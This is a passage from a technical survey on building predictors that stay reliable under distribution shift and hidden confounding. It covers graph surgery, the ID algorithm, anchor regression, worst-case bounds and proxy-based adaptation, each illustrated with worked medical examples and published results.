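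The death rate among patients on the ward is then 7.3 per cent, and a model trained on them without severity would predict this figure. If all the patients stayed on the ward, 12 per cent would die. The plug-in approach gives 12 per cent because its second step averages over all the patients. Guessing a new patient's severity from age and history would not correct the ordinary model, because the guess adds no information to those two variables.

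The plug-in approach depends heavily on the first model, which is hard to fit if H is something as complicated as the text of a phone call. Coston and colleagues therefore also propose a *doubly robust* version. It estimates the probability π(V, H) that a case receives action a, and the second model then predicts

μ(V, H) + (1/π(V, H)) × (T − μ(V, H))

for cases that received the action, and μ(V, H) for the others. Here, μ is the prediction of the first model. The added term corrects its mistakes, with more weight on cases that rarely received the action. A severe patient on the ward counts four times, for instance, because only one in four severe patients stays there. The extra error from estimating π and μ is at most proportional to the product of their two errors, so it is small if either model is good.

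In a simulation with 500 features, 100 of them unavailable for new cases, the mean squared error was 16.6 for the ordinary method, 12.3 for the plug-in approach and 11.1 for the doubly robust version. The ordinary method can still be the most accurate when there is little confounding, because it has less to estimate.

Coston and colleagues also used over 30,000 calls from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to predict whether a family would be offered services if its case were investigated. The error was 0.290 for the ordinary method, 0.249 for the plug-in approach and 0.248 for the doubly robust one. No one knows what would have happened in the cases that were not investigated, so Coston and colleagues had to estimate these errors under the same assumptions that the methods rely on. An unrecorded confounder would make both the predictions and the error estimates wrong.

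These methods assume that new cases come from the same population as the training data. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a separate population, such as another hospital. This requires the further assumption that T(a) is independent of the hospital given V. The assumption holds, for example, if T(a) is independent of the hospital given both V and H, and H has the same distribution in both hospitals for a given V. It would fail in the invented example if patients of the same age and history tended to arrive at the new hospital with more severe pneumonia.

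Barnatchez and colleagues construct prediction intervals meant to contain the outcome 90 per cent of the time. In their simulations, a method that ignored the hidden confounders missed this target at every sample size, and the gap grew with the number of hidden confounders. Their own methods came close to 90 per cent. They warn that these methods may fail if a confounder is missing from the training data too, or if the populations differ in ways that V does not capture.

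*LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025) considers a related case in which the training data contain the confounders themselves, but the doctor has only a partial text description of a new patient's confounders.

### Sensitivity analysis

A developer who has neither a trial nor a record of the confounder can calculate how much a confounder of a given strength would change the result. This is called *sensitivity analysis*, and Schulam and Saria recommend it for counterfactual models.

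In the confounded screening example, let g be the direct effect of one unit of smoking on the fall in blood pressure. The regression estimates the drug's effect plus g/3, so the true effect is 2/3 − g/3. The developer can try several values of g, subtract the corresponding drug effect and refit the predictor. The actual value of g is −1, which the developer doesn't know:

| Assumed g | Drug effect subtracted | Error at w = 2 | Error at w = −3 |
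|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 3.32 |
| −0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 2.26 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| −1.5 | 1.17 | 1.79 | 1.29 |

The developer can observe only the errors at w = 2, which are lowest under the wrong assumption that smoking has no direct effect. The developer therefore has to choose g using medical knowledge. Even knowing only the sign of g helps. If smoking raises blood pressure and smokers get more of the drug, the regression underestimates the drug's effect, so the developer should subtract at least 0.67C.

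The divisor of 3 also depends on how strongly smoking is related to the dose among equally ill patients, which was not recorded. The developer would have to get this from a survey or try several values for it too.

*Inferring Comprehensive Cohort Causal Effects in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) presents such an analysis with two unknown parameters for unmeasured confounding. A comprehensive cohort includes both people who agree to random assignment and people who choose their own treatment. The paper plots the estimated treatment effect against the two parameters and marks the combinations at which the estimate would be zero. Readers can then judge whether confounding of that strength is plausible.

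## What can be done when no set of observed variables is stable?

In the screening example, no stable set of recorded variables carries information about meningitis. Counterfactual Normalization addresses this by assuming additive effects on blood pressure. Another approach is to predict T from an interventional distribution, which describes patients in a hypothetical hospital without the unstable mechanism.

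### Adjusting for a recorded confounder

Suppose first that the hospital does record smoking, D. It can then compute the distribution of T under an intervention on medication, C, by comparing patients with the same smoking status and averaging over smoking:

p(T | do(C)) = Σ_d p(T | C, D = d) × p(D = d)

This is *back-door adjustment*. A back-door path from C to T starts with an arrow into C, as in C ← D → T. The formula is valid if C does not affect any of the recorded confounders and they block every back-door path. An ordinary model of p(T | C) also averages over smoking, but it weights by p(D | C), which depends on the prescribing policy.

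In Subbaswamy and Saria's simulation, 64 per cent of patients with the chronic condition had T in one hospital and 16 per cent in the other. Half the patients smoked, so back-door adjustment averages the rates for smokers and non-smokers, (70 + 10)/2, and gives 40 per cent for both hospitals. Patients without the condition get the same figure, because the condition does not affect T.

Landeiro and Culotta adapted the formula in 2016 to make text classifiers robust to changes in the relationship between a confounder Z and the target T, as *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) describes. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) applies it to clinical notes from two institutions, with the institution as the confounder. The protection is incomplete if T affects the features X, as a diagnosis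 affects the words in a note, because by Bayes' rule p(T | X, Z) then depends on p(T | Z), the distribution that changes.

### Intervening on the variable that shifts

Without a record of smoking, the hospital can't use this formula. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy et al.) introduces the *graph surgery estimator*, which can still use medication and blood pressure. It intervenes on the variable whose mechanism shifts and conditions on the others.

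In the screening graph, the joint distribution is a product of four mechanisms:

p(D) × p(T | D) × p(C | D) × p(Y | T, C)

An intervention on C removes the factor p(C | D), which is the prescribing policy. Summing the remaining factors over D leaves p(T) × p(Y | T, C), so

p(T | Y, do(C)) = p(T) × p(Y | T, C) / Σ_t p(t) × p(Y | t, C).

Everything on the right can be learned from the training records, with any type of model. No patient's treatment changes, because the hypothetical intervention sets C to the dose the patient is already taking.

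In the linear version with normal noise, the formula gives (2/3)(Y − C), the same predictor as Counterfactual Normalization. But it doesn't need additive effects. Suppose that low blood pressure occurs in these shares of patients:

| | No beta blocker | Beta blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 60% | 90% |
| No meningitis | 10% | 20% |

The drug adds 30 percentage points in one group and 10 in the other, so the hospital can't subtract the same effect for both. If 10 per cent of all patients have meningitis, the surgery estimator puts the risk at 0.09/(0.09 + 0.18), or 33 per cent, for a patient with low blood pressure who takes beta blockers.

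This figure is stable, but it may not match the actual frequency of meningitis among such patients. If 20 per cent of patients on beta blockers have meningitis, the frequency among those with low blood pressure is 53 per cent, but it falls to 19 per cent if 5 per cent have meningitis. The estimate is correct where prescribing is unrelated to meningitis.

### When a formula exists

An interventional distribution is *identifiable* if it is the same in all causal models with the same graph and the same distribution of recorded variables. The *ID algorithm*, developed by Tian, Shpitser and Pearl, finds a formula for the distribution if it is identifiable and reports failure otherwise.

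The algorithm first replaces each unrecorded common cause with a double-headed arrow between the variables it affects. It then puts variables in the same group if a chain of double-headed arrows connects them. The joint distribution is the product of one factor per group. The algorithm can remove a variable's mechanism if none of the variable's children is in the same group as the variable. To remove it, the algorithm sums the variable out of its group's factor. It then repeats the check on the smaller graph.

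In the screening graph, the edge T ↔ C replaces smoking. The groups are {T, C} and {Y}, with factors p(T, C) and p(Y | T, C). The only child of C is Y, which is in the other group. Summing C out of p(T, C) gives p(T), and multiplying this by p(Y | T, C) gives the formula above.

If smoking also affects blood pressure directly, all three variables are in one group. The algorithm then rejects the query because C is in the same group as its child Y. No other method could find a formula from the records alone, because two causal models in the confounded example produce identical records but different drug effects, 1 and 2/3. The estimator can still use p(T | do(C)), which equals p(T), so it predicts the average of T for everyone.

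If the developer's graph leaves out the arrow from smoking to blood pressure, the algorithm accepts the query. With normally distributed noise, surgery then gives the same faulty predictor as Counterfactual Normalization did in that example.

### The full search

The complete procedure has four steps:

1. Mark every recorded variable whose mechanism can shift, and call this set M. If the mechanism of an unrecorded variable can shift, mark the recorded variables it affects.
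2. For each subset Z of the other features, including the empty set, run the ID algorithm on p(T | Z, do(M)). If T is in M, skip this step.
3. Repeat the search with an intervention on T as well, since this can make an otherwise unidentifiable query identifiable.
4. Fit all the identifiable candidates and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out training data.

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that any predictor this search returns is stable. Selection nodes point only to variables in M, and the intervention deletes all arrows into M, so no path from a selection node remains. They also prove that if the search fails, no stable predictor of this kind exists. This follows because the search tries every subset and the ID algorithm succeeds whenever a distribution is identifiable.

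The second theorem covers only what can be determined from the records and graph. In the confounded example, a developer who knew the drug's effect from a randomised trial could still use the stable predictor (Y − C)/2.

Surgery also works on every problem that has a stable conditioning set. The proof shows that a stable p(T | Z) can always be rewritten as an interventional distribution, in two steps:

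- If Z contains a variable that shifts, no active back-door path can join that variable to T. Such a path would meet the arrow from the selection node at a collider, and conditioning on the variable would open it. So conditioning on the variable gives the same result as intervening on it.
- If a shifting variable is outside Z, it can have no active directed path to T, because the selection node would then reach T through it. An intervention on it therefore leaves the prediction unchanged.

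The screening example shows that surgery solves strictly more problems, since the only stable conditioning set there is the empty one.

In 500 simulations with the same graph structure and random weights, surgery was the only consistently stable method. It used 1,000 samples from one environment, while the subset search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues used 10,000 samples from ten environments. The subset search should have selected the empty set, but in 70 per cent of runs it selected all the features and behaved like ordinary regression. Surgery used the correct graph in these simulations. On real bicycle-rental data, where the graph was a guess, its results were mixed.

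### When the mechanism of T shifts

If the mechanism of T shifts, no conditioning set is stable, but surgery can intervene on T too. This also applies when smoking becomes more common, because smoking is unrecorded and affects T. In the screening graph, the only remaining factor is p(Y | T, C), and the estimator becomes

p(Y | T, C) / Σ_t p(Y | t, C).

This amounts to treating all values of T as equally likely before seeing the blood pressure. In the linear version, the prediction is Y − C, and its mean squared error is 1 instead of 2/3. The error stays at 1 no matter how common smoking or illness becomes.

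For a yes/no target, the estimated probabilities can be far from the true ones. In the vaccination example, the estimator gives anyone with a drop in blood pressure a 90 per cent chance of meningitis, but the true chance was 50 per cent before the campaign and about 8 per cent after it. The estimator still ranks patients with the drop above those without it, so it may be useful for deciding whom to examine first. A hospital that knows its own rate of meningitis can get the correct probability by using that rate instead of equal weights.

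### Is surgery the safest choice?

A stable predictor doesn't necessarily have the lowest possible worst-case error. Subbaswamy and colleagues give two conditions under which surgery with all the features achieves that minimum. Both require p(T | Z, do(M)) to be identifiable when Z contains every feature outside M. One also requires this distribution to equal an ordinary conditional distribution, and the other requires that it not depend on the values of M.

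The second condition covers some problems with no stable conditioning set. Suppose the dose of a drug, C, affects T only through the drug's concentration in the blood, Z, and that doctors give higher doses to smokers, who are also at greater risk of T. The dosing policy varies, and nobody records smoking. Using either the dose or the concentration as an input opens the path Δ → C ← D → T. Using neither leaves Δ → C → Z → T active. Surgery gives

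p(T | Z, do(C)) = Σ_c p(T | Z, C = c) × p(C = c),

which is back-door adjustment with the dose as the recorded confounder of concentration and T. The result does not depend on the patient's own dose, so the theorem applies.

The linear screening example meets neither condition, but no predictor has a lower worst-case error there than the surgery predictor, whose error is 2/3 at every w. In the hospital with w = 0, doses are unrelated to smoking, and with normal noise the best possible predictor is (2/3)(Y − C), so no predictor has an error below 2/3 in that hospital.

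But surgery can also do worse than using no features at all, as *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves. For example, suppose a laboratory has two machines and 20 per cent of its patients are ill. The first machine gives a positive result for every ill patient and a quarter of the healthy ones. The second is broken and gives random results. Staff choose which machine to use and may take the patient's condition into account.

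Surgery intervenes on the choice of machine and predicts a 50 per cent chance of illness after a positive result on the first machine, zero after a negative one, and 20 per cent after any result on the second, which is broken. If the choice of machine is unrelated to illness, the mean squared error is between 0.10 and 0.16. If staff send all the ill patients to the broken machine and all the healthy ones to the other, the error is 0.178. Predicting 20 per cent for everyone has an error of 0.16 however staff assign patients to machines.

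For graphs without hidden variables, Liu and colleagues prove that using all the stable information is safest if T has no direct arrow into a non-shifting descendant of one of its shifting children. The laboratory example does not meet this condition because illness affects both the choice of machine and the result. Held-out training data may not reveal the problem, because they come from the old policies. Liu and colleagues instead train a network to set the shifting variables to maximise each candidate's error, then choose the candidate whose maximum error is lowest.

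They compared the two ways of choosing features on records of 757 people from an Alzheimer's disease study, using some age groups for training and others for testing. The features chosen by held-out error had a worst-case error of 1.07, compared with 0.89 for those chosen by the new method. They also showed that many subsets must give the same predictions, which left 25,307 groups to check instead of over 33 million subsets. This cut the estimated computing time from 6.4 years to 42 hours.

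### Conditioning, intervening and counterfactuals

In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy and colleagues arrange stable distributions in three levels according to how precisely they can remove an unstable arrow from the graph:

| Level | Operation | Effect on the graph | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditioning | Blocks or opens whole paths | Training data |
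| 2 | Intervening | Deletes all arrows into a variable | An identifiable query |
| 3 | Computing a counterfactual | Can delete a single arrow | Usually also the form of the structural equation |

*Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) proves that an intervention deletes exactly these arrows, whatever values it sets.

The levels are nested, so every stable distribution at one level can also be expressed at the next. In the screening example, surgery deletes D → C and Counterfactual Normalization deletes C → Y, but both methods keep the useful arrow T → Y.

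Subbaswamy and colleagues also give a graph in which only a counterfactual keeps all the stable information. To make it concrete, suppose that age, X, affects T, and an unrecorded gene, G, affects both T and a rash, Z. The illness also makes the rash worse, by an amount λ that differs between hospitals because they treat rashes differently:

- T = X + G + e2
- Z = λT + G + e4

All the independent terms have variance 1. Conditioning on the rash, Z, is unstable. Intervening on Z deletes the unstable arrow T → Z from the illness, but also the stable arrow G → Z from the gene. That leaves only age to predict T, with an error of 2. The counterfactual Z(T = ∅), the rash the patient would have had without the illness, equals G + e4. It keeps the information about the gene, and combining it with age lowers the error to 1.5.

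However, to compute this counterfactual for a new patient, the hospital would have to subtract λT from Z. It doesn't know T, which is what it is trying to predict, and it may not know its own value of λ. The example shows that a more informative stable distribution exists, but not that anyone can use it. Counterfactual Normalization avoids this problem because it subtracts the effect of a recorded variable, which is the same in every hospital.

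### Bounds when no formula exists

If a query isn't identifiable, the data can still rule out some answers. Suppose 60 per cent of pneumonia patients stay on an ordinary ward and 10 per cent of them die. If everyone stayed on the ward, at least 6 per cent of all patients would die. The other 40 per cent might all survive there or all die, so the death rate would be between 6 and 46 per cent. Robins and Manski derived bounds of this kind in 1989 and 1990. Records of more patients would not narrow the interval, because nobody can observe what would have happened on the ward to patients who were treated elsewhere.

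Researchers have since extended such bounds to new environments. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls a causal effect *partially transportable* if the available data and the graph restrict its probability in the new environment to an interval narrower than 0 to 1. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calculates such intervals by splitting the query into causal factors. If a training environment shares a factor with the new environment, the method takes the factor from there, and it bounds the remaining factors.

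*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) bounds a predictor's error by finding the highest error compatible with the training data and the selection diagram. Suppose a yes/no feature X is the only cause of a yes/no target T. Each individual's T can then respond to X in four ways: always yes, always no, the same as X, or the opposite of X. A model of an environment therefore only needs to assign a probability to each combination of a response and a value of X. The method maximises the error over all such models that reproduce the training data and agree on every mechanism the environments share. In this small case, the calculation is a linear program, which a computer can solve exactly.

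When there are more variables, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent the mechanisms with neural networks, using the same network for every environment that shares a mechanism. They then use gradients to search for the environment where the predictor's error is highest. A second algorithm adds data from that environment, retrains the predictor and repeats until the worst-case error stops rising.

One of their simulations has ten recorded causes of T. T is 1 if an odd number of them are present, but an unrecorded factor reverses T in 20 per cent of cases. A feature W nearly always equals this factor in the two training environments. An effect of T, which we call Z, equals T in 90 per cent of cases and W in the rest. The mechanisms of W and the causes can shift. The equations imply the following worst cases:

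| Inputs | Training errors | Worst possible error |
|---|---|---|
| The causes and W | 1% and 4% | 100% |
| The causes | 20% and 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% and 5% | 10% |

The first model is always wrong if W becomes the opposite of the unrecorded factor. If the causes also shift, W can become the opposite of T in every case, and the model based on Z is then wrong in 10 per cent of cases. The model based on Z is still safer than the model based on the causes.

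The gradient search ranked the models correctly but gave worst-case errors of about 90 per cent for the first model and 5 per cent for the third. The theorem behind the method guarantees a valid bound only if the search finds the true maximum. If the search stops before then, its estimate is too low, so a developer shouldn't treat the result as a safety guarantee.

Data from the new environment may not help much either. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) gives an example with one feature, X, and a hidden common cause of X and T. One training environment has the same mechanism for T as the new environment, and another has the same mechanism for X. These environments still don't determine the probability of T given X in the new environment, which could take any value within the bounds. In this example, data from the new environment can't significantly improve on the predictor with the lowest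 worst-case error.

The confounded screening example shows how a developer might use such a calculation. Suppose the developer considers only the two causal models that fit the training records, one with a drug effect of 2/3 and the other with a drug effect of 1, and knows that the policy w stays between −3 and 3. The highest errors in that range are:

| Predictor | Drug effect 2/3 | Drug effect 1 |
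|---|---|---|
| No inputs | 2 | 2 |
| (15/23)(Y − (2/3)C) | 0.91 | 3.32 |
| (Y − C)/2 | 1.83 | 1.50 |
| (Y − 0.95C)/2 | 1.67 | 1.66 |

The last predictor isn't stable under either possibility, but it has the lowest worst-case error of the four. If w had no limits, every linear predictor that used medication or blood pressure would have unlimited error under at least one possibility. The developer's safest choice would then be to predict the average for everyone.

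Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study this problem for linear models with hidden confounding and shifts of limited size. They choose the predictor that minimises the highest error over all allowed shifts and all parameter values compatible with the training data. They prove that existing robust methods are not optimal when the training environments do not determine the worst-case error. In tests on gene expression data, the gap between those methods and their predictor grew as more of the test data came from environments unlike those used in training.

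## When does discarding unstable variables make predictions worse?

In the screening example, the ordinary predictor has a lower error than the counterfactual one in the training hospital (0.55 against 0.67) and in others with a similar prescribing policy. The case for giving up that advantage rests on three premises:

- The unstable relationships can change by any amount.
- Developers should judge a predictor by its worst-case error.
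- The distribution of T given its recorded causes is the same in every environment.

If all three hold, the error of a predictor that relies on an unstable relationship can be arbitrarily large, while the error of one that uses only the recorded causes of T has a limit. In practice, any of the three can fail.

### Average error and worst-case error

In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy and colleagues compare a stable predictor with an *oracle*, the best predictor for each environment given all the recorded variables. The stable predictor's *regret* is its error minus the oracle's. For linear models with normal noise, they prove that the best stable predictor has no regret in environments where the unstable coefficients are zero, because there is then no unstable information to use.

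They also state that if there is one unstable relationship, the oracle's error falls to zero as that relationship gets stronger. This is true in their example, where the unstable arrow runs from T to a recorded variable, but not in general. In the screening example, the oracle's error is (2 + w²)/(3 + 2w²). It falls from 0.67 at w = 0 towards 0.5 as the policy becomes more extreme, because smoking doesn't fully explain T even when it is known perfectly. The regret in this example is therefore never more than 0.17.

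A developer who trains in one environment doesn't have an oracle for the others, so Subbaswamy and colleagues also simulated predictors trained at a single value of the unstable coefficient. They drew the coefficients for 1,000 new environments at a time from a normal distribution centred on the training value, with a standard deviation between 1 and 4. The ordinary predictor had lower average regret than the stable predictor when the standard deviation was below 3.1, but its worst error was higher at every standard deviation.

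The screening example gives a similar result. Suppose the policies w in new hospitals are normally distributed around the training value of 2, with standard deviation σ. The ordinary predictor's average error is then (66 + 4σ²)/121:

| σ | Ordinary predictor | Counterfactual predictor | Lowest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

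At σ = 1, the ordinary predictor is more accurate in about 92 per cent of hospitals. At σ = 2, it is still more accurate in two-thirds of them, but its average error is slightly higher because it is worse by a larger margin in the rest.

The last column is for the best linear predictor based on medication and blood pressure. At σ = 2, this predictor is (14/23)(Y − C) + (2/23)C, which gives the unstable term about half the weight it has in the ordinary predictor. A developer who cares about average error therefore does better to reduce the weight of an unstable variable than to remove it. But this depends on new policies being centred on the training policy. If they averaged zero, the counterfactual predictor would be best.

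Subbaswamy and colleagues propose a procedure that starts with the stable predictor and adds unstable features as long as they lower the average error across the environments the developer expects. In their simulation, the resulting predictor's worst-case error was as high as the ordinary predictor's until the standard deviation reached about 3.3. They suggest that worst-case error may be the better criterion in safety-critical work.

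### Shifts of limited size

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) argue in *Anchor regression* that shifts are seldom arbitrarily large and that guarding against shifts of any size makes predictions needlessly inaccurate. For example, doctors cannot prescribe unlimited doses, and many differences between hospitals are moderate. Anchor regression guards against shifts up to a chosen size.

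It requires an *anchor*, A, which is a recorded variable that none of the other variables affects, such as the hospital a record comes from. The method splits a linear predictor's errors into a part that A can predict and a remainder. If A is the hospital, the predictable part is the average error in each hospital. *Anchor regression* chooses the coefficients that minimise

mean square of the remainder + γ × mean square of the part A predicts.

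Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary regression. A larger γ penalises predictors that are too high on average in some hospitals and too low in others. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear causal model, this sum equals the highest mean squared error over shifts that move the variables in the same directions as the anchor did in training, but up to √γ times as far. As γ grows, the solution approaches the instrumental variables estimate. This estimate is the causal effect of the features if the anchor affects T only through them and is unrelated to any hidden confounder.

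In one of their examples, A is 1 in half the records and −1 in the rest, and H is a hidden confounder:

- X = A + H + noise
- T = X + 2H + noise

H and both noise terms have variance 1. In a new environment, a fixed shift t replaces A. The equations imply these errors:

| Predictor | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2.24 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, (5/3)X | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
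| Anchor regression with γ = 5, (9/7)X | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Causal effect, X | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The shifts in training had size 1. The causal predictor is the best of the three only if a new shift is larger than about 3.5. If the new shift is smaller than about 1.5, ordinary regression is best. The developer therefore has to guess the size of future shifts to choose γ.

The anchor is needed only for training, and *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) notes that it is typically unavailable in the test data. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) cites an extension of anchor regression to nonlinear regression.

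Anchor regression protects against shifts in average values, but not against changes in how strongly variables are related. In the screening example, every variable has a mean of zero under any prescribing policy, so if the hospital is the anchor, it predicts none of the error. Anchor regression then gives the same result as ordinary regression for every γ.

### A shift in an unobserved cause of T

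Like smoking in the screening example, an unrecorded cause of T can shift while the mechanism of T stays the same. If U is such a cause and X stands for the recorded ones, then

p(T | X) = Σ_u p(T | X, U = u) × p(U = u | X).

The first factor is stable, but the second can change with U, so even the recorded causes of T may be an unstable set of inputs.

Suppose X is a recorded risk factor for an illness, U is unrecorded smoking, and W is a laboratory test for nicotine:

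- T = X + U + e
- W = U + noise

X, U, e and the noise are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The test does not cause the illness, so a developer who uses only causes would leave it out. The table shows what happens if smoking rises by 3 units in a new town, or if a new machine gives readings that are 3 units too high:

| Predictor | No shift | Smoking rises by 3 | Machine reads 3 too high |
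|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| X + W/2 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| X + W | 2 | 2 | 11 |

If smoking rises by 3, so does T. The predictor X misses the whole increase, which adds 9 to its squared error. Adding W/2 captures half of the increase, so the remaining 1.5 units add only 2.25. If the machine instead reads 3 units too high, W/2 adds 1.5 units of error. Any increase in smoking makes the test more useful, but once the machine's error exceeds about 1.4 units, using the test makes predictions worse than using X alone.

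If the training hospitals differ in how much people smoke, anchor regression moves from X + W/2 towards X + W as γ increases. If they differ in how their machines are calibrated, it moves towards X. It therefore does not protect against types of shift that did not occur in training.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which a hidden cause shifts. The predictor based on the true causal effect did worse than both ordinary regression and anchor regression at every shift size they plotted.

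### Does hidden confounding explain why ordinary models do well?

In several benchmark studies, ordinary models with all the available features have done at least as well in new environments as models restricted to causes. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute this to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. They measure how much a model's predictions reveal about T using *mutual information*, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Their central proposition covers cases where the features cause T or T causes the features, but not both. With E for the environment, it states that

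I(T; prediction) = I(features; T | E) − I(features; T | prediction).

The first term on the right is the information the features contain about T within an environment, and the second is information that the prediction does not use. Reddy and colleagues conclude that models should learn relationships specific to each environment instead of relying only on those that all environments share.

The proof relies on two inequalities. When the features cause T, for instance, the inequalities are that knowing T cannot weaken the dependence between features and environment, and that knowing the features cannot strengthen the dependence between T and environment. But these two changes in dependence are always equal, so both inequalities can hold only if both changes are zero.

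The equation itself can also fail. Suppose an unrecorded pollutant affects everyone in one region and nobody in another, and exposure raises both T and a feature that barely affects T. Within each region, the feature is almost useless for predicting T, so the right-hand side is close to zero. In the pooled data, the feature helps predict T because it indicates which region a person lives in.

Reddy and colleagues also argue that adding proxies for the hidden confounder makes p(T | features) differ less between environments. They assume that only the confounder's distribution shifts, which excludes the case of the faulty nicotine machine.

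Their experiments use public datasets on outcomes such as hospital readmission and food stamp receipt. They compare three nested sets of features, and report these average accuracies in new environments:

| Features | XGBoost (decision trees) | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Clear causes | 69.9% | 69.7% |
| Clear and plausible causes | 76.7% | 73.8% |
| All | 77.0% | 73.3% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from adding plausible causes. Adding the remaining features raises XGBoost's accuracy by 0.3 points and lowers the neural network's by 0.5. The results are therefore a good argument against defining causes very strictly, but weak evidence that non-causal proxies help.

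Reddy and colleagues also estimate how much the relationship between features and outcome varies between environments. For seven of the eight datasets, their estimate is about 2 bits, which cannot be right because a yes/no outcome carries at most 1 bit of information. Even a correct estimate would not show whether the variation came from a hidden confounder or a changed mechanism.

### Choosing variables from unlabelled data

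A developer who can't know in advance whether a proxy will be reliable might decide after seeing the new patients' features. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, propose a way to do this:

1. Fit a separate predictor for each subset of features, using the pooled training data.
2. Summarise the features in each training environment, for example by their standard deviations and correlations.
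3. Train a selector that uses this summary to choose the subset, or a weighted average of the predictors, with the lowest error.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled patients and apply the selector.

If a worn-out machine adds random noise to the nicotine test, the results vary more than usual. A selector trained on data from hospitals with such machines can drop the test because of this extra variation.

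Zuo and Wang tested the method in a simulation with one recorded cause of T, one hidden cause and a proxy. The environments differ in the mean of the hidden cause, or in the amount of noise added to either the recorded cause or the proxy. The standard setting has 20 training environments for each type of shift:

| Setting | Recorded cause only | Cause and proxy | Adaptive selection |
|---|---|---|---|
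| Standard | 3.38 | 2.29 | 2.11 |
| No shifts in the training data | 3.83 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| 5 environments per type, very noisy outcomes | 3.52 | 2.49 | 2.80 |

Most of the improvement over predicting from the recorded cause alone comes from including the proxy. Adaptive selection improves predictions slightly more, provided the training data include disrupted proxies and enough environments to learn from.

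Zuo and Wang also tried letting every coefficient vary with the summary, which gave an error of 1.81 in the standard setting. When they added eight irrelevant features, the error rose to 3.02, compared with 2.15 for adaptive selection, because the model also had to estimate how the coefficients of those features varied.

With enough data, the selector provably comes close to the best one of its type. The proof assumes that the training environments and the new one are random draws from the same population of environments, so it gives no guarantee for an unprecedented shift.

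They also show that some shifts cannot be distinguished using unlabelled data. In the nicotine example, the test results rise by 3 whether people smoke more or the machine reads too high, and X does not change in either case, so the unlabelled data are identical even though the best predictors differ. A hospital that knew the reason could use X + W/2 + 1.5 if smoking had risen, or X + (W − 3)/2 if the machine was wrong, with an error of 1.5 either way. If it guessed wrong, its error would be 10.5. Data from some diagnosed patients in the new town would settle the question, because their average T is 3 units higher only if smoking has risen.

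On real data, the gains were small. Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bicycle rentals from four weather variables, with each day as an environment. The mean squared error was 33.8 for adaptive selection and 35.1 for ordinary regression. Invariant causal prediction found no stable subset and had an error of 47.4, while the version with varying coefficients did best, at 30.4. Adaptive selection always used a weighted average of the subset predictors in this test, so the result doesn't show that dropping a variable is better than reducing its weight. Cross-validation always chose γ = 1 for anchor regression, which makes it the same as ordinary regression. In a second test on incomes in different US states, adaptive selection had an error of 0.614 and ordinary regression 0.617, a difference much smaller than the variation between groups of states.

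### Correcting for the hidden cause

If a developer knows that only the hidden cause has shifted, unlabelled data can be used to correct the predictions. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, consider a population made up of subgroups, such as smokers and non-smokers, whose shares differ between hospitals. Let p be the distribution in the training hospital and q the one in the new hospital. If nothing changes within the subgroups,

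q(T | X) ∝ Σ_u p(T | X, u) × p(u | X) × q(u)/p(u).

The last factor gives more weight to subgroups that are more common in the new hospital. The method estimates this factor by comparing how often each value of X occurs in the two hospitals.

Suppose that 60 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers have a cough. Among people with a cough, 50 per cent of the smokers and 10 per cent of the non-smokers have the illness. In the training town, 20 per cent of people smoke, so 28 per cent have a cough, and 27 per cent of those with a cough are ill. In the new town, 44 per cent have a cough. If only the share of smokers has changed, 60 per cent of people there must smoke, and the formula gives a 43 per cent risk of illness for someone with a cough. If the extra coughs were due to pollen, this correction would be wrong.

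This calculation requires a record of who smoked in the training data. Without one, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues need two more variables there: a proxy, such as the region where a patient lives, and a *concept*, such as a doctor's summary of the patient's infection. For variables with a finite number of values, they prove that the correct predictor can be found under these conditions:

- Only the shares of the subgroups change between hospitals.
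- Within a subgroup, the proxy is unrelated to all the other variables.
- Within a subgroup, the features are related to T only through the concept.
- The features and the proxy each have at least as many possible values as there are subgroups, and all the variables depend on the subgroup strongly enough to tell the subgroups apart.
- Every subgroup in the new hospital also occurs in the training data.

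The method recovers the subgroups without identifying which one contains the smokers, but this doesn't matter because the formula sums over all of them. The new hospital only has to supply unlabelled features.

*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) uses an approach from proximal causal learning that avoids recovering the hidden variable. It looks for a function of recorded variables that matches T on average at every level of the hidden variable. In the nicotine example, this function is X + W. Regression in a single hospital would not find it, because the noise in the test reduces the weight on W to 1/2. But if the test averages 2 units higher in one training hospital than in another, and T is also 2 units higher there among patients with the same X, the weight must be 1.

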